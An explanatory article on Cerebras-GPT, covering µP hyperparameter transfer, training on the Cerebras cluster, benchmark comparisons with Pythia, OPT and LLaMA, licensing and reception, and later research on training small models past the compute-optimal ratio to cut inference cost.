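Before training, researchers choose settings that training does not adjust, such as the learning rate and the spread of the random starting values. The best settings for a small model are usually wrong for a large one. In a test on small image classifiers, *Tensor Programs V* (2022) found that the best learning rate shifted about tenfold as their width grew from 256 to 8,192.

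*Tensor Programs V* (2022) describes maximal update parameterization (µP), a set of rules for scaling a model's starting weights, learning rates and internal signals according to its width, so that settings tuned on a narrow model also work on a wide one.

Rescaling is needed because each output of a layer is a sum of all the inputs, each multiplied by one parameter, and a wider layer has more terms in the sum. At the start of training the parameters are random, so positive and negative terms partly cancel and the sum grows with the square root of the width. A layer ten times wider gives outputs about 3.2 times larger. µP makes the starting parameters smaller to offset this growth.

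After an update, the terms no longer cancel. Each parameter has moved in the direction that reduces the error on the inputs just seen, and because the next inputs are similar, the changes mostly shift the sum the same way. Their combined effect grows in proportion to the layer's width, so µP divides the learning rate by the same factor, which is ten for a layer ten times wider.

µP keeps the learning rate unchanged for the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. The model looks up only one row of this table at a time, so the table's updates do not grow with the model's width, and a lower learning rate would leave it almost untrained in a wide model. µP also scales down the scores from which the model computes the next token's probabilities, and the scores that layers use to compare tokens with one another.

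The Cerebras team tuned its settings on a model 256 values wide and applied them to models up to ten times wider. The table shows how µP converts the settings for the wider models.

| Setting | Tuned model, width 256 | 2.7-billion model, width 2,560 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, hidden layers | 0.006 | 0.0006 |
| Learning rate, token table | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Spread of starting values, most hidden layers | 0.08 | 0.025 |
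| Multiplier on the final scores | 1 | 0.1 |

The ordinary version of the 2.7-billion-parameter model used a learning rate of 0.0002 throughout.

EleutherAI, which later wrote a practical guide to µP with Cerebras, gives a way to check with little compute that the rules are working. It trained two-layer models of several widths for ten updates each and recorded the average size of the values inside them. With the usual settings, these values grew in proportion to width. The growth disappeared as EleutherAI added the guide's corrections one at a time.

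### The 200-run search and its results

To find settings for its µP models, the team trained a 40-million-parameter model 200 times on 600 million tokens, with randomly chosen settings each time. It then used the best combination, without further tuning, on models from 111 million to 2.7 billion parameters.

| Parameters | Loss, usual settings | Loss, µP | Task accuracy, usual settings | Task accuracy, µP |
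|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 million | 2.608 | 2.588 | 31.5% | 32.5% |
| 256 million | 2.349 | 2.359 | 34.7% | 35.1% |
| 590 million | 2.181 | 2.155 | 37.0% | 37.9% |
| 1.3 billion | 1.997 | 1.984 | 41.0% | 41.9% |
| 2.7 billion | 1.834 | 1.846 | 46.2% | 46.1% |

Dey and colleagues report that µP lowered the loss by 0.43 percent on average, measured against the fitted curve. Compared directly with ordinary models of the same size, the µP models' loss was only 0.3 percent lower on average, and at two of the five sizes it was higher. The team thinks it was lucky with the ordinary settings for the 2.7-billion-parameter model. They also report that µP raised accuracy on the seven reasoning and reading tests by a relative 1.7 percent, or about 0.6 percentage points.

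The larger benefit of µP was predictability. The µP models' distances from the curve had a standard deviation of 0.04 percent, compared with 0.66 percent for the ordinary models. Some of that closeness is probably luck, since repeating a single run changes the loss by about 0.35 percent.

The models compared also differ in ways other than µP. The µP models were tuned with a 200-run search, while the ordinary ones mostly reused learning rates from earlier papers. Two of the ordinary models also followed a different learning rate schedule, which the team had found to be slightly worse. The seven models Cerebras first released all use the ordinary settings, and the 6.7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models were never trained with µP.

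*Tensor Programs V* had tested the method at a larger scale by tuning a 40-million-parameter model and transferring the settings to a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The tuning cost 7 percent as much as pre-training the large model. On the paper's tests, the resulting model performed comparably to OpenAI's 13-billion-parameter model. However, it also used a different kind of attention and higher-precision arithmetic than OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter model, which weakens the evidence for the method. It did worse than that model on one test when the prompt included several examples.

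### What the search saves

The 200 trial runs took about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs in total, by the counting method in the Cerebras-GPT paper. That is roughly 60 hours on one H100, or $160 at the lower October 2026 rental price. Small models use chips less efficiently than large ones, so the actual cost would be somewhat higher.

Running the same search on the 2.7-billion-parameter model would take 200 runs at about $2,100 each, or roughly $420,000, more than nine times the cost of training the 13-billion-parameter model once. A small team would instead copy the settings of an earlier model of similar size. This works tolerably if someone has already trained a similar model, but, as EleutherAI points out, a team with a new design or training algorithm has no earlier settings to copy.

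Poor settings can also make a run fail, and a failed run at full size may cost a small team most of its budget. µP removes one common cause of failure, but bad data and broken hardware can still ruin a run. According to EleutherAI, a later project tested changes to its recipe on a 111-million-parameter model, then applied them to a 3-billion-parameter model. The larger model performed about as well as 7-billion-parameter models of the time and took 3.3 times less compute to train. µP accounts for only part of that saving, because the rest of the recipe also contributed.

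Later work found that the transfer is limited because the best settings under µP still shift with the number of layers. In *Don't be lazy*, Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed this by training models with 2 to 128 layers. They fixed it by scaling down each layer's contribution as the number of layers grows. For models with about 1.9 billion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the fix saved 12 percent of the compute at the best width-to-depth ratio and 34 percent for a model with 179 layers. The Cerebras-GPT search partly avoided this problem because its small model had 32 layers, the same number as the 2.7-billion-parameter model.

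Differences in run length are harder to handle. The search used runs of 600 million tokens, and the largest µP model trained on 88 times as many. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) shows that the best settings do not carry over unchanged to longer training. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research finding that the transfer works mainly early in training unless researchers also adjust weight decay, which steadily pulls the parameters toward zero. Researchers are also still extending the method to new designs, and *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) considers it for models that combine attention with another kind of layer.

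### Cerebras's machines and the trouble with 16-bit numbers

Cerebras trained the models on Andromeda, a cluster of 16 of its CS-2 computers. Each CS-2 is built around one very large processor with 40 GB of on-chip memory and a peak speed of 7.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second in 16-bit arithmetic. The cluster's peak speed about equals that of 120 H100s.

A large model often does not fit in the memory of one graphics chip, so engineers have to divide its layers or matrices among many chips that constantly exchange results. In the launch announcement, Dey and colleagues point to EleutherAI's 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, which was spread over 96 chips using three ways of dividing the work. Cerebras instead keeps the parameters on separate servers, which stream them to the CS-2s for every update and collect the corrections that come back. Each CS-2 runs the whole model on its own share of the text,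 so adding machines requires only a change to a configuration file.

In the team's tests, speed rose almost in proportion to the number of machines, with 16 CS-2s running 14.5 to 15.9 times as fast as one when each machine kept the same workload. The seven final runs total 3.1 × 10²² FLOPs. The cluster could have done that in three days at its peak speed, but Cerebras says the work took a few weeks. The difference reflects the gap between real and peak speed, plus any time spent on tests and restarts. The training recipe does not depend on these machines. Under the assumptions used earlier, 120 rented H100s would finish the same seven runs in a little over a week.

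Some of the difficulties came from the standard 16-bit number format, FP16, which saves memory and time in training but can represent only a narrow range of sizes, so very small numbers become zero. Engineers usually prevent this by multiplying the corrections to a model's parameters by a large factor before storing them and dividing it out afterward. This was not enough in models with more than about 1.3 billion parameters, because a few corrections became so large that the factor had to shrink, and many of the small ones then became zero. Some parameters received no correction, and others grew far too quickly.

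The team switched to bfloat16, a format with less precision but a much wider range, and used it for every model it released. This reduced the problem but did not remove it. After 84 billion tokens, the gap between the largest model's loss on training text and on unseen text was growing. The team took this as a sign that the model's updates had become too noisy, so it used 50% more text for each update for the rest of the run.

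### A release that was also an advertisement

Cerebras sells these machines and access to them. In November 2022, Cerebras and the cloud company Cirrascale began offering to train GPT-type models for customers at fixed prices, on clusters including Andromeda. Four months later, Cerebras presented Cerebras-GPT in a press release as evidence that its systems could do work that usually takes hundreds or thousands of graphics chips, and advertised on-demand access to Andromeda. The company has since listed on the NASDAQ. In a 2026 press release, the chipmaker AMD described Cerebras systems as available in the cloud and on customers' own premises.

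Cerebras's commercial motive affects some findings more than others. Anyone can download the models and the Pile and measure the losses again, but the claims about speed and ease of use rest on the company's own tests. Cerebras judged efficiency mainly by training compute, a natural measure for a company that sells training machines. The paper does include a formula that also accounts for running a model after training.

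## How Cerebras-GPT compared with other open models of 2023

Cerebras's main claim was that its models performed better for a given amount of training compute than any other publicly downloadable model. Dey and colleagues tested this by comparing them with Meta's OPT and EleutherAI's GPT-J (6.1 billion parameters), GPT-NeoX (20 billion) and Pythia family.

Pythia is the closest comparison because EleutherAI trained it on the same text, the Pile. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with one version of each trained on the original Pile and another on a cleaned copy. Every model trained on about 300 billion tokens, a figure other laboratories had copied from GPT-3, so the smallest got more than 4,000 tokens per parameter and the largest about 25. The team used one design for every size so that researchers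 could study how size affects learning, even though it expected that design to hurt the smaller models. Pythia still did about as well as OPT models of the same size, which had trained on as many tokens from a broader mix of text.

### The seven tests

The tests cover common sense, reading and school science. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short scene, and in PIQA it picks which of two ways of doing a household task would work. People score about 95 percent on both. In WinoGrande, the model works out what a pronoun refers to, such as whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large." In Lambada, the model predicts the last word of a passage, which depends on sentences much earlier in the passage. ARC and OpenBookQA consist of multiple-choice science questions, and ARC has an easy set and a challenge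 set.

Random guessing would average about 29 percent, since four of the tests offer four options, two offer two, and a guess on Lambada is almost always wrong. The smallest Cerebras-GPT model averaged 31.5 percent, so it had learned very little of what these tests measure.

The scores also depend on how the testing software picks a model's answer. Dey and colleagues took the option the model gave the highest total probability, a method that favors short options. When they adjusted for length, their largest model's score rose from 51 to 68 percent on HellaSwag and from 29 to 41 percent on OpenBookQA, but fell from 71 to 67 percent on the easy ARC questions. They published adjusted scores only for their own models, so the comparisons below use the unadjusted ones.

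### Equal size, unequal compute

| Model | Training compute (FLOPs) | Loss on the Pile | Average on the seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 2.7B | 6.1 × 10²¹ | not given | 51.0% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 6.1 × 10²¹ | 1.720 | 51.3% |
| Cerebras-GPT 2.7B | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 1.834 | 46.2% |
| GPT-J 6.1B | 1.7 × 10²² | 1.613 | 55.6% |
| OPT 6.7B | 1.4 × 10²² | not given | 54.8% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1.4 × 10²² | 1.626 | 54.0% |
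| Cerebras-GPT 6.7B | 6.3 × 10²¹ | 1.704 | 51.2% |
| OPT 13B | 2.7 × 10²² | not given | 55.6% |
| Pythia 12B | 2.4 × 10²² | 1.582 | 56.2% |
| Cerebras-GPT 13B | 2.3 × 10²² | 1.572 | 57.0% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 6.4 × 10²² | 1.519 | 58.4% |

Below 13 billion parameters, the Cerebras-GPT models were the weakest of their size. Pythia 2.8B used 5.5 times as much training compute as Cerebras-GPT 2.7B and did better on all seven tests. Pythia 6.9B used 2.2 times as much as Cerebras-GPT 6.7B and also did better on all seven. Someone who only wanted to download and run a model had no reason to choose Cerebras-GPT at these sizes, because the Pythia models cost about the same to run and EleutherAI had already paid for their extra training.

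At about 13 billion parameters the two recipes are nearly the same, since 300 billion tokens is close to 20 per parameter. Cerebras-GPT 13B had the best average of its group and the top score on four of the seven tests, but its lead was small. Its loss was 0.6 percent lower than that of the slightly smaller Pythia 12B, while repeat runs of a small model differ by about 0.35 percent. With five worked examples in the prompt, Cerebras-GPT averaged 58.1 percent and Pythia 57.7.

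### Equal compute, unequal size

Cerebras-GPT compares better with models trained with the same amount of compute. Cerebras-GPT 2.7B and Pythia 410M each took about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs to train. The Cerebras model had a lower loss (1.834 against 1.971) and a higher average score on the tests (46.2 percent against 41.9). But it is 6.6 times larger, so it needs about 6.6 times as much compute per token to run.

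The advantage shrinks as training compute grows. Cerebras-GPT 6.7B and Pythia 2.8B both took a little over 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs to train. Cerebras-GPT had a slightly lower loss, 1.704 against 1.720, but the test averages were practically equal at 51.2 and 51.3 percent. With five examples in the prompt, Pythia led 52.7 to 51.6. The Cerebras model is 2.4 times larger, so it would cost 2.4 times as much to run for no gain on these tests.

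The scaling law that Cerebras fitted to its own models gives another way to measure the compute saved. It predicts how much compute a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter would need to match each Pythia model's loss.

| Pythia model | Tokens per parameter | Compute used (FLOPs) | Compute for the same loss at 20 tokens per parameter | Parameters needed at 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
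| 410M | 730 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 3.4 × 10²⁰ | 1.4 billion |
| 1B | 300 | 2.2 × 10²¹ | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 2.8 billion |
| 2.8B | 107 | 6.1 × 10²¹ | 4.3 × 10²¹ | 5.5 billion |
| 6.9B | 43 | 1.4 × 10²² | 1.3 × 10²² | 9.7 billion |
| 12B | 25 | 2.4 × 10²² | 2.2 × 10²² | 13 billion |

The recipe saves 69 percent of the training compute in the top row and 29 percent in the middle one. At the chip speed and lower rental price assumed earlier, the middle row's saving cuts the training cost from $11,600 to about $8,300, but the resulting model costs twice as much to run. The savings in the bottom two rows are too small to trust, because the fitted law's prediction of a model's loss can be off by 1 percent, and closing a gap of that size takes about 22 percent more compute.

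### What "state-of-the-art training efficiency" meant

Dey and colleagues wrote that all their models had state-of-the-art training efficiency on both loss and the seven tests, meaning that no other public model they tested did better for the same number of pre-training FLOPs. Their measurements support the claim for loss. On the seven tests, the claim fails at about 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, where Pythia 2.8B matched Cerebras-GPT 6.7B, and the version of Pythia 2.8B trained on the cleaned Pile scored higher, 52.6 percent to 51.2, with slightly less compute.

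The claim leaves out the cost of running the models. In the release announcement, Cerebras said that Cerebras-GPT consumed less energy than any publicly available model, but the paper counts arithmetic operations and gives no energy measurements. insideHPC's *Cerebras Databricks Stoke Generative AI Arena with Open Source LLMs* (2023) repeated claims by Cerebras and the software company Databricks that their models needed relatively few parameters and performed like ChatGPT at lower cost. But Cerebras-GPT needs more parameters than its rivals to reach the same loss, and Dey and colleagues did not compare it with ChatGPT or train it to follow instructions.

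A day after the release, Takano (2023) argued in *Cerebras GPT is Not Following the Chinchilla Scaling Law* that the models had been trained on too little text. He used DeepMind's fitted formula, in which the best ratio of tokens to parameters rises with compute and reaches 92 at Chinchilla's budget. As further evidence, he noted that Cerebras-GPT needs many more parameters than Pythia to reach the same loss.

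Pythia's advantage at equal size does not show that Cerebras chose the wrong ratio, since a compute-optimal model should be larger than a heavily trained one with the same loss. Takano's argument from the formula is stronger, but it depends on rounded constants. He calculated that changing the two exponents by 0.01 each would lower the figure from 92 to about 24. For the 590-million-parameter model's compute budget, the published constants give about 38 tokens per parameter, and Cerebras's trials had found almost no difference in loss between 20 and 40.

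### Other differences between the models

Besides tokens per parameter, the models differed in architecture and vocabulary. GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and Pythia mark the order of tokens with rotary position embeddings, which modestly lower the loss and cope better with long passages, while Cerebras-GPT uses the older method from GPT-2 and GPT-3. The EleutherAI models also run two parts of each layer in parallel, which speeds up training but may make models of this size slightly worse. GPT-NeoX and Pythia have a vocabulary designed for the Pile.

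Dey and colleagues were surprised that their largest model did better than the others, whose makers had changed the GPT design to improve it. They list these differences as possible causes but did not test them separately. The ratio of training tokens to parameters cannot explain everything. GPT-NeoX trained on only slightly more than 20 tokens per parameter, yet its loss was about 1.2 percent higher than the Cerebras scaling law predicts for its compute. The formula that Cerebras fitted to DeepMind's results puts the penalty for that ratio below 0.1 percent.

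The comparison leaves out LLaMA, probably the strongest rival, which Meta had announced a month earlier. Dey and colleagues expected the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA to beat their model on the tests because it had trained on four times as many tokens, but they could not get access to it to check. Their "state of the art" claim therefore applied only to the models Cerebras could obtain.

### The quality of the text

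Cerebras trained on the Pile without removing repeated passages, and later work suggests that this lowered its models' accuracy somewhat. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a large collection of filtered web pages with duplicates removed, and compares otherwise identical models trained on different collections. With 1 billion parameters and 27 billion training tokens, the model trained on the Pile averaged 53.4 percent on six tests, and the one trained on RefinedWeb averaged 56.2 percent. With 3 billion parameters and 60 billion tokens, the scores were 57.9 and 59.8 percent.

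Filtering the Pile and removing duplicates also raised the 1-billion-parameter model's score, from 53.4 to 55.2 percent, but discarded 66 percent of the collection. By Cerebras's count, that would leave roughly 125 billion tokens, enough at 20 tokens per parameter for a model of about 6 billion parameters. A team using Cerebras's recipe and only the Pile could not have trained a 13-billion-parameter model on the cleaned text without repeating it.

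It is less clear how much of the gain comes from removing duplicates. Biderman and colleagues found no clear benefit when they compared their two sets of Pythia models. Dey and colleagues tested the same models and found that those trained on deduplicated data scored a relative 1.2 percent higher on average. The gain was 1.3 percentage points at 2.8 billion parameters and only 0.2 at 12 billion. The RefinedWeb team removed duplicates from the Pile with stricter settings than its makers had used and measured a gain of 1.1 points.

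### Bias

Cerebras also ran CrowS-Pairs, a test made of sentence pairs in which one sentence is more stereotyped than the other. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives a higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence, so 50 means no overall preference. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 67.2, the 175-billion-parameter OPT 69.5 and the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA 66.6. Every Cerebras-GPT model had a lower average than these three, but the 13-billion-parameter model scored worse than at least one of them in six of the nine categories, which include gender, religion and age.

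Bias scores rose with model size in both Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, so a small model's low score may mean only that it has learned less about language, including its stereotypes. When Dey and colleagues matched models by training compute, Cerebras-GPT scored 1 to 2 percent higher than Pythia. They suggest that models trained more efficiently also pick up the biases in the text more efficiently, possibly because the models are larger.

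### What each release allowed

Cerebras released its models under the Apache 2.0 license, so businesses could use them as well as researchers. TechTarget contrasted this with Google, Meta and OpenAI, which did not offer their models to researchers and businesses on such terms. AIwire (2023) noted that LLaMA was open only for research, and researchers had to ask Meta for the parameters. Meta also limited OPT to research and shared the largest OPT model, with 175 billion parameters, only on request. OpenAI had launched GPT-4 two weeks before Cerebras-GPT without releasing the model's parameters or disclosing its design, training data, hardware or training settings.

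A company that wanted to build a product on a downloaded model in March 2023 therefore could not legally use LLaMA. It could use Cerebras-GPT or Pythia, which both have Apache 2.0 licenses. Cerebras claimed only to have released the first GPT models that combined DeepMind's ratio with that license, a narrower claim than the press coverage suggested.

Pythia offered more than Cerebras-GPT for research on how models learn. EleutherAI published 154 saved copies of each model from different points in training, along with software that reproduces the exact order of the training text. Biderman and colleagues used these to repeat the last part of several training runs with most masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones, which reduced the models' gender bias on a targeted test. Cerebras originally released only finished models and later added saved copies from partway through training.

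### Reception and use

Reuters' *AI computing startup Cerebras releases open source ChatGPT-like models* reported the launch the same day and quoted the company's chief executive, Andrew Feldman, on the trend toward closing off AI that had been open. Programmers took up the models quickly. Willison's *Downloading and converting the original models (Cerebras-GPT)* reported that Georgi Gerganov had added support for them to ggml, the library behind llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on ordinary computers.

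*LaMini-LM* (Wu, Waheed and colleagues, 2023) found that the smaller Cerebras-GPT models did worse than GPT-2 models of similar size, which OpenAI had released in 2019. The paper took existing models of many kinds, including the four Cerebras-GPT models from 111 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and trained them further on 2.58 million instructions with answers written by an OpenAI model. The GPT-2 models did better both before and after this training, on standard tests and in the judgment of human raters. Wu and colleagues recommended their GPT-2 versions and none of the Cerebras ones. The GPT-2 models were slightly larger, but the likelier reason is that the small Cerebras models were trained on so little text, only 2.2 billion tokens for the smallest.

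The family was used more as a subject of study and a point of comparison. The RefinedWeb team compared its own models with Cerebras-GPT and other public models. RylanSchaeffer, who reported the 13-billion-parameter model's weak results on other text, had chosen the family because Cerebras designed it for studying scale. Another user of the download site, anrattie, put the same model in a collection named *Scaling Laws Project*, which suggests a similar purpose.

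Public interest was modest. Cerebras's page for its largest model had 647 likes in April 2025, and the figures in anrattie's collection suggest about 1,800 downloads a month. Hugging Face's *Cerebras-GPT-13B* discussion board had 11 threads after about three years, some opened by automated accounts and several about trouble installing the model. These counts miss anyone who ran a converted copy from elsewhere, but they do not suggest that many businesses relied on the model.

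*Distributed LLMs and Multimodal Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, still mistakenly describes the 256-million-parameter Cerebras-GPT as particularly suitable for phones and other small devices because it follows DeepMind's ratio. On a phone, the memory and compute needed to run a model matter, but the compute used to train it does not. The 160-million-parameter Pythia trained on the cleaned Pile is smaller, yet it has a lower loss (2.204 against 2.349) and a higher test average (37.6 percent against 34.7), although it took about 30 times as much compute to train.

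## 2023 to 2025: training small models past the optimum to make them cheap to run

People who download a model pay to run it but not to train it. A ratio of training tokens to parameters chosen to save training compute leaves them with a larger and slower model than they need, which is why the Pythia models were better to download than Cerebras-GPT below 13 billion parameters. Meta had abandoned the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter before Cerebras-GPT came out, and within about a year it was training a small model on nearly 2,000 tokens per parameter.

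### Trillions of tokens for small models

Meta's LLaMA models of February 2023 have between 7 billion and 65 billion parameters. Touvron and colleagues explained in *LLaMA* (2023) that DeepMind's rule ignores the cost of inference, which becomes critical when serving a model at scale. For a given level of quality, they preferred the model that runs fastest, even if a larger one would need less training to reach it. DeepMind's rule would give a 10-billion-parameter model 200 billion tokens, but Meta's 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after 1 trillion. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of its parameters.

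Meta trained each new version of Llama on more text. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) says the smaller Llama 3 models were trained with extra compute to make inference more efficient. It mentions distillation as another way to get a capable small model.

| Model | Maker | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras-GPT 6.7B (2023) | Cerebras | 6.7 billion | 133 billion | 20 |
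| LLaMA-7B (2023) | Meta | 6.6 billion | 1 trillion | 150 |
| BTLM-3B-8K (2023) | Cerebras | 2.6 billion | 627 billion | 240 |
| Llama 2 7B (2023) | Meta | 6.6 billion | 2 trillion | 300 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | Meta | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 |
| OLMo-1B (2024) | Allen Institute for AI | about 1 billion | 3 trillion | about 3,000 |

Llama 3 8B took about 94 times as much compute as a model of its size would take at 20 tokens per parameter.

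Smaller teams copied the approach. *TinyLlama* (2024) cites LLaMA's argument about inference and tests how a small model behaves when trained on far more text than DeepMind's rule recommends. The team trained its latest version on 2 trillion tokens.

### Cerebras changes its own recipe

Later in 2023, Cerebras departed from the ratio with BTLM-3B-8K, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that can handle passages of up to 8,192 tokens. In *BTLM-3B-8K*, Dey, Soboleva and colleagues (2023) note that the most popular models on the download site Hugging Face had 7 billion parameters, and that phones and many laptops lack the memory to run them. BTLM needs about 3 GB of memory when each parameter is stored in four bits, and it uses 2.5 times less compute per token than a 7-billion-parameter model.

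The team trained it on 627 billion tokens, using 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would have trained a model with about 10 billion parameters. The text came from RedPajama, a public collection of 1.21 trillion tokens. Cerebras cut the collection roughly in half by removing very short documents and repeated passages, and released the result, SlimPajama, along with the model.

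The table gives average accuracy in percent on four groups of tests.

| Model | Training compute (FLOPs) | Common sense | Reading | World knowledge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTLM-3B-8K | 1.3 × 10²² | 59.9 | 50.0 | 36.6 | 28.1 |
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B | 4.4 × 10²² | 59.5 | 50.0 | 40.1 | 27.5 |
| LLaMA-7B | 4.3 × 10²² | 63.7 | 52.1 | 45.3 | 35.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 9.3 × 10²² | 63.4 | 53.2 | 47.5 | 45.8 |

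In the paper's subtitle, the team claims that BTLM performs like a 7-billion-parameter model. It performs as well as some models of that size, such as RedPajama-INCITE-7B, but not as well as Meta's. Its MMLU score is only slightly above the 25 percent expected from guessing. It also did worse on world knowledge than every 7-billion-parameter model the team tested. The team suggests that a small model has less room to store facts in its parameters, whereas in a reading test the facts are in the passage.

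BTLM is almost the same size as the 2.7-billion-parameter Cerebras-GPT model and took 12 times as much compute to train. It scored 65.8 percent on WinoGrande, compared with 55.9 percent for the Cerebras-GPT model, and 77.2 percent on PIQA, compared with 70.1 percent. Longer training explains only part of the improvement, because BTLM was also trained on cleaner text and had a newer design.

### Adding inference to the bill

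The original Cerebras-GPT paper had already included a way to weigh training against use. Dey and colleagues defined the total compute F as

F = f_train + n × f_token

where f_train is the compute for pre-training, n is the number of tokens the model will process at inference, and f_token is the compute for each of them. At 20 tokens per parameter, this is roughly 120N² + 2nN.

The Cerebras-GPT paper plots loss against total compute (training plus inference) for 20 billion, 200 billion and 2 trillion inference tokens. Most Cerebras-GPT models had a lower loss than Pythia for the same total compute until use reached roughly 200 billion tokens. Beyond that, Pythia's smaller models saved more compute at inference than their longer training had added.

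The 200 billion figure comes from reading three charts, but a simple calculation gives a similar answer. By Cerebras's scaling law, a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter would need 2.8 billion parameters and 1.1 × 10²¹ training FLOPs to match the loss of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, which took 2.2 × 10²¹. Pythia uses about 3.6 billion fewer FLOPs on every token it processes, so it offsets its extra training compute after about 300 billion tokens. A commercial service that handles a billion tokens a day would process that many in ten months.

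Dey and colleagues expected a ratio between those of the two families to give the lowest loss for most levels of use. They advised organizations and governments to estimate future use before setting a training budget, because a heavily trained model that few people run won't save enough compute in use to make up for the extra compute used to train it.

### A worked example

Cerebras's formula for the loss penalty of missing the best ratio shows how such a trade works at the scale of LLaMA-7B:

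ΔL = 0.023 × (ln √(20/τ))²

A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens has τ = 143 tokens per parameter. The logarithm is then −0.98, its square is 0.97, and the penalty is 2.2 percent. Training takes 4.2 × 10²² FLOPs. With that much compute, the scaling law predicts a loss of 1.533 at the best split between parameters and tokens, so this model should reach about 1.567. A 15-billion-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter should reach the same loss with much less compute.

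| | Small model, long training | Larger model, compute-optimal training |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion | 15 billion |
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 0.3 trillion |
| Training compute | 4.2 × 10²² FLOPs | 2.7 × 10²² FLOPs |
| Training cost at $2.74 per chip-hour | $80,000 | $51,000 |
| Predicted loss | 1.567 | 1.567 |
| Inference compute per token | 14 billion FLOPs | 30 billion FLOPs |
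| Memory at two bytes per parameter | 14 GB | 30 GB |

Training the smaller model takes an extra 1.5 × 10²² FLOPs, but the model saves 16 billion FLOPs on each token it processes, so it makes up for the extra compute after about 0.9 trillion tokens. A service handling ten billion tokens a day would reach that point in about three months. A research group that runs the model for ten billion tokens in total would recover only about 1 percent of the extra compute.

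The calculation assumes that a chip reaches the same share of its peak speed during inference as during training, which is rarely true when a model writes text. If the chip reached only 1 percent while writing, instead of the 40 percent assumed for training, each token would take 40 times as much chip time and the smaller model would break even after about 23 billion tokens.

The same formulas give a penalty of 12 percent for a model like Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. A compute-optimal model with about 24 billion parameters would have the same predicted loss and need one eleventh of the training compute. The smaller model would make up for its extra training compute after processing about 21 trillion tokens in use. Each further increase in the ratio of tokens to parameters brings a smaller benefit, and the model must be used far more to justify it.

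These numbers illustrate the tradeoff but can't be used to predict how any particular model will perform. Cerebras fitted the scaling law to its own runs on the Pile and the penalty formula to DeepMind's results on MassiveText. All of those models used older designs, and Llama 3 8B took more than 30 times as much training compute as the largest Cerebras-GPT run. Meta also trained on different text, and better text lowers the loss at any ratio of tokens to parameters.

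### How small a model should be for a given amount of use

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, worked out the best size systematically. The researchers were at Databricks, which had bought MosaicML, a company that trained models for customers. DeepMind had fixed the training compute and looked for the lowest loss. Sardana and colleagues instead fixed the loss and looked for the model size N and number of training tokens D that reach it with the least total compute,

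6ND + 2NT

where T is the number of tokens the model will process over its lifetime. For the loss they used DeepMind's fitted formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. At the cheapest combination of N and D,

αA/N^α = (βB/D^β) × (1 + T/3D)

If nobody runs the model, T is zero and this becomes DeepMind's condition. As T grows, the right-hand side grows, so the left-hand side must grow too, which requires a smaller model. The equations have no general exact solution, so the team solved them numerically.

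Suppose a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model and expects to run the model on 2 trillion tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model takes 4.5 × 10²² FLOPs to train and 5.2 × 10²² to run. A 7-billion-parameter model needs about 1.24 trillion training tokens to match its quality, and takes 5.2 × 10²² FLOPs to train but only 2.8 × 10²² to run. The smaller model therefore uses 17 percent less compute in total.

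The team also minimized cost in dollars, using late-2023 rental prices. It assumed that chips reach 50 percent of peak speed when they train a model or read a prompt, but only 1 percent when they generate text. The table shows its recommendations for both goals. The first column gives the size of the compute-optimal model whose loss the smaller model has to match.

| Model to match | Expected use (tokens) | Least compute | Lowest cost |
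|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 200 billion | 5.4 billion on 367 billion tokens (68 per parameter) | 2.9 billion on 929 billion (320) |
| 13 billion | 1 trillion | 8.3 billion on 967 billion (116) | 4.3 billion on 3.1 trillion (720) |
| 30 billion | 5 trillion | 16.4 billion on 3.3 trillion (200) | 8.6 billion on 12.1 trillion (1,400) |
| 70 billion | 10 trillion | 41.6 billion on 7.9 trillion (190) | 21.5 billion on 27 trillion (1,260) |

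The savings in these rows are 3 to 16 percent in compute but 34 to 58 percent in dollars, because generating text uses chips so inefficiently. In the third row, the total cost of training and running the model falls from $10.8 million to $4.5 million. The model recommended in that row is close in size and training length to Llama 3 8B.

These calculations assume that developers know, before training a model, roughly how much people will use it. They also treat models with equal loss as equally useful. BTLM's weak results on world knowledge suggest that a small model may lack facts that a larger one with the same loss would have, although these experiments did not compare the two at equal loss.

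### Testing ratios up to 10,000

DeepMind mostly tested ratios below 100 tokens per parameter, so the recommendations in the right-hand column are far outside its data. A 2023 essay by de Vries suggested that a model smaller than about 30 percent of the compute-optimal size could never match the compute-optimal model's performance, however much text it was trained on.

Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, using 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Loss and the error rate on a broad set of tests kept falling with more text across this whole range. At every ratio from 20 to 500 tokens per parameter, loss fell at about the same rate as compute increased.

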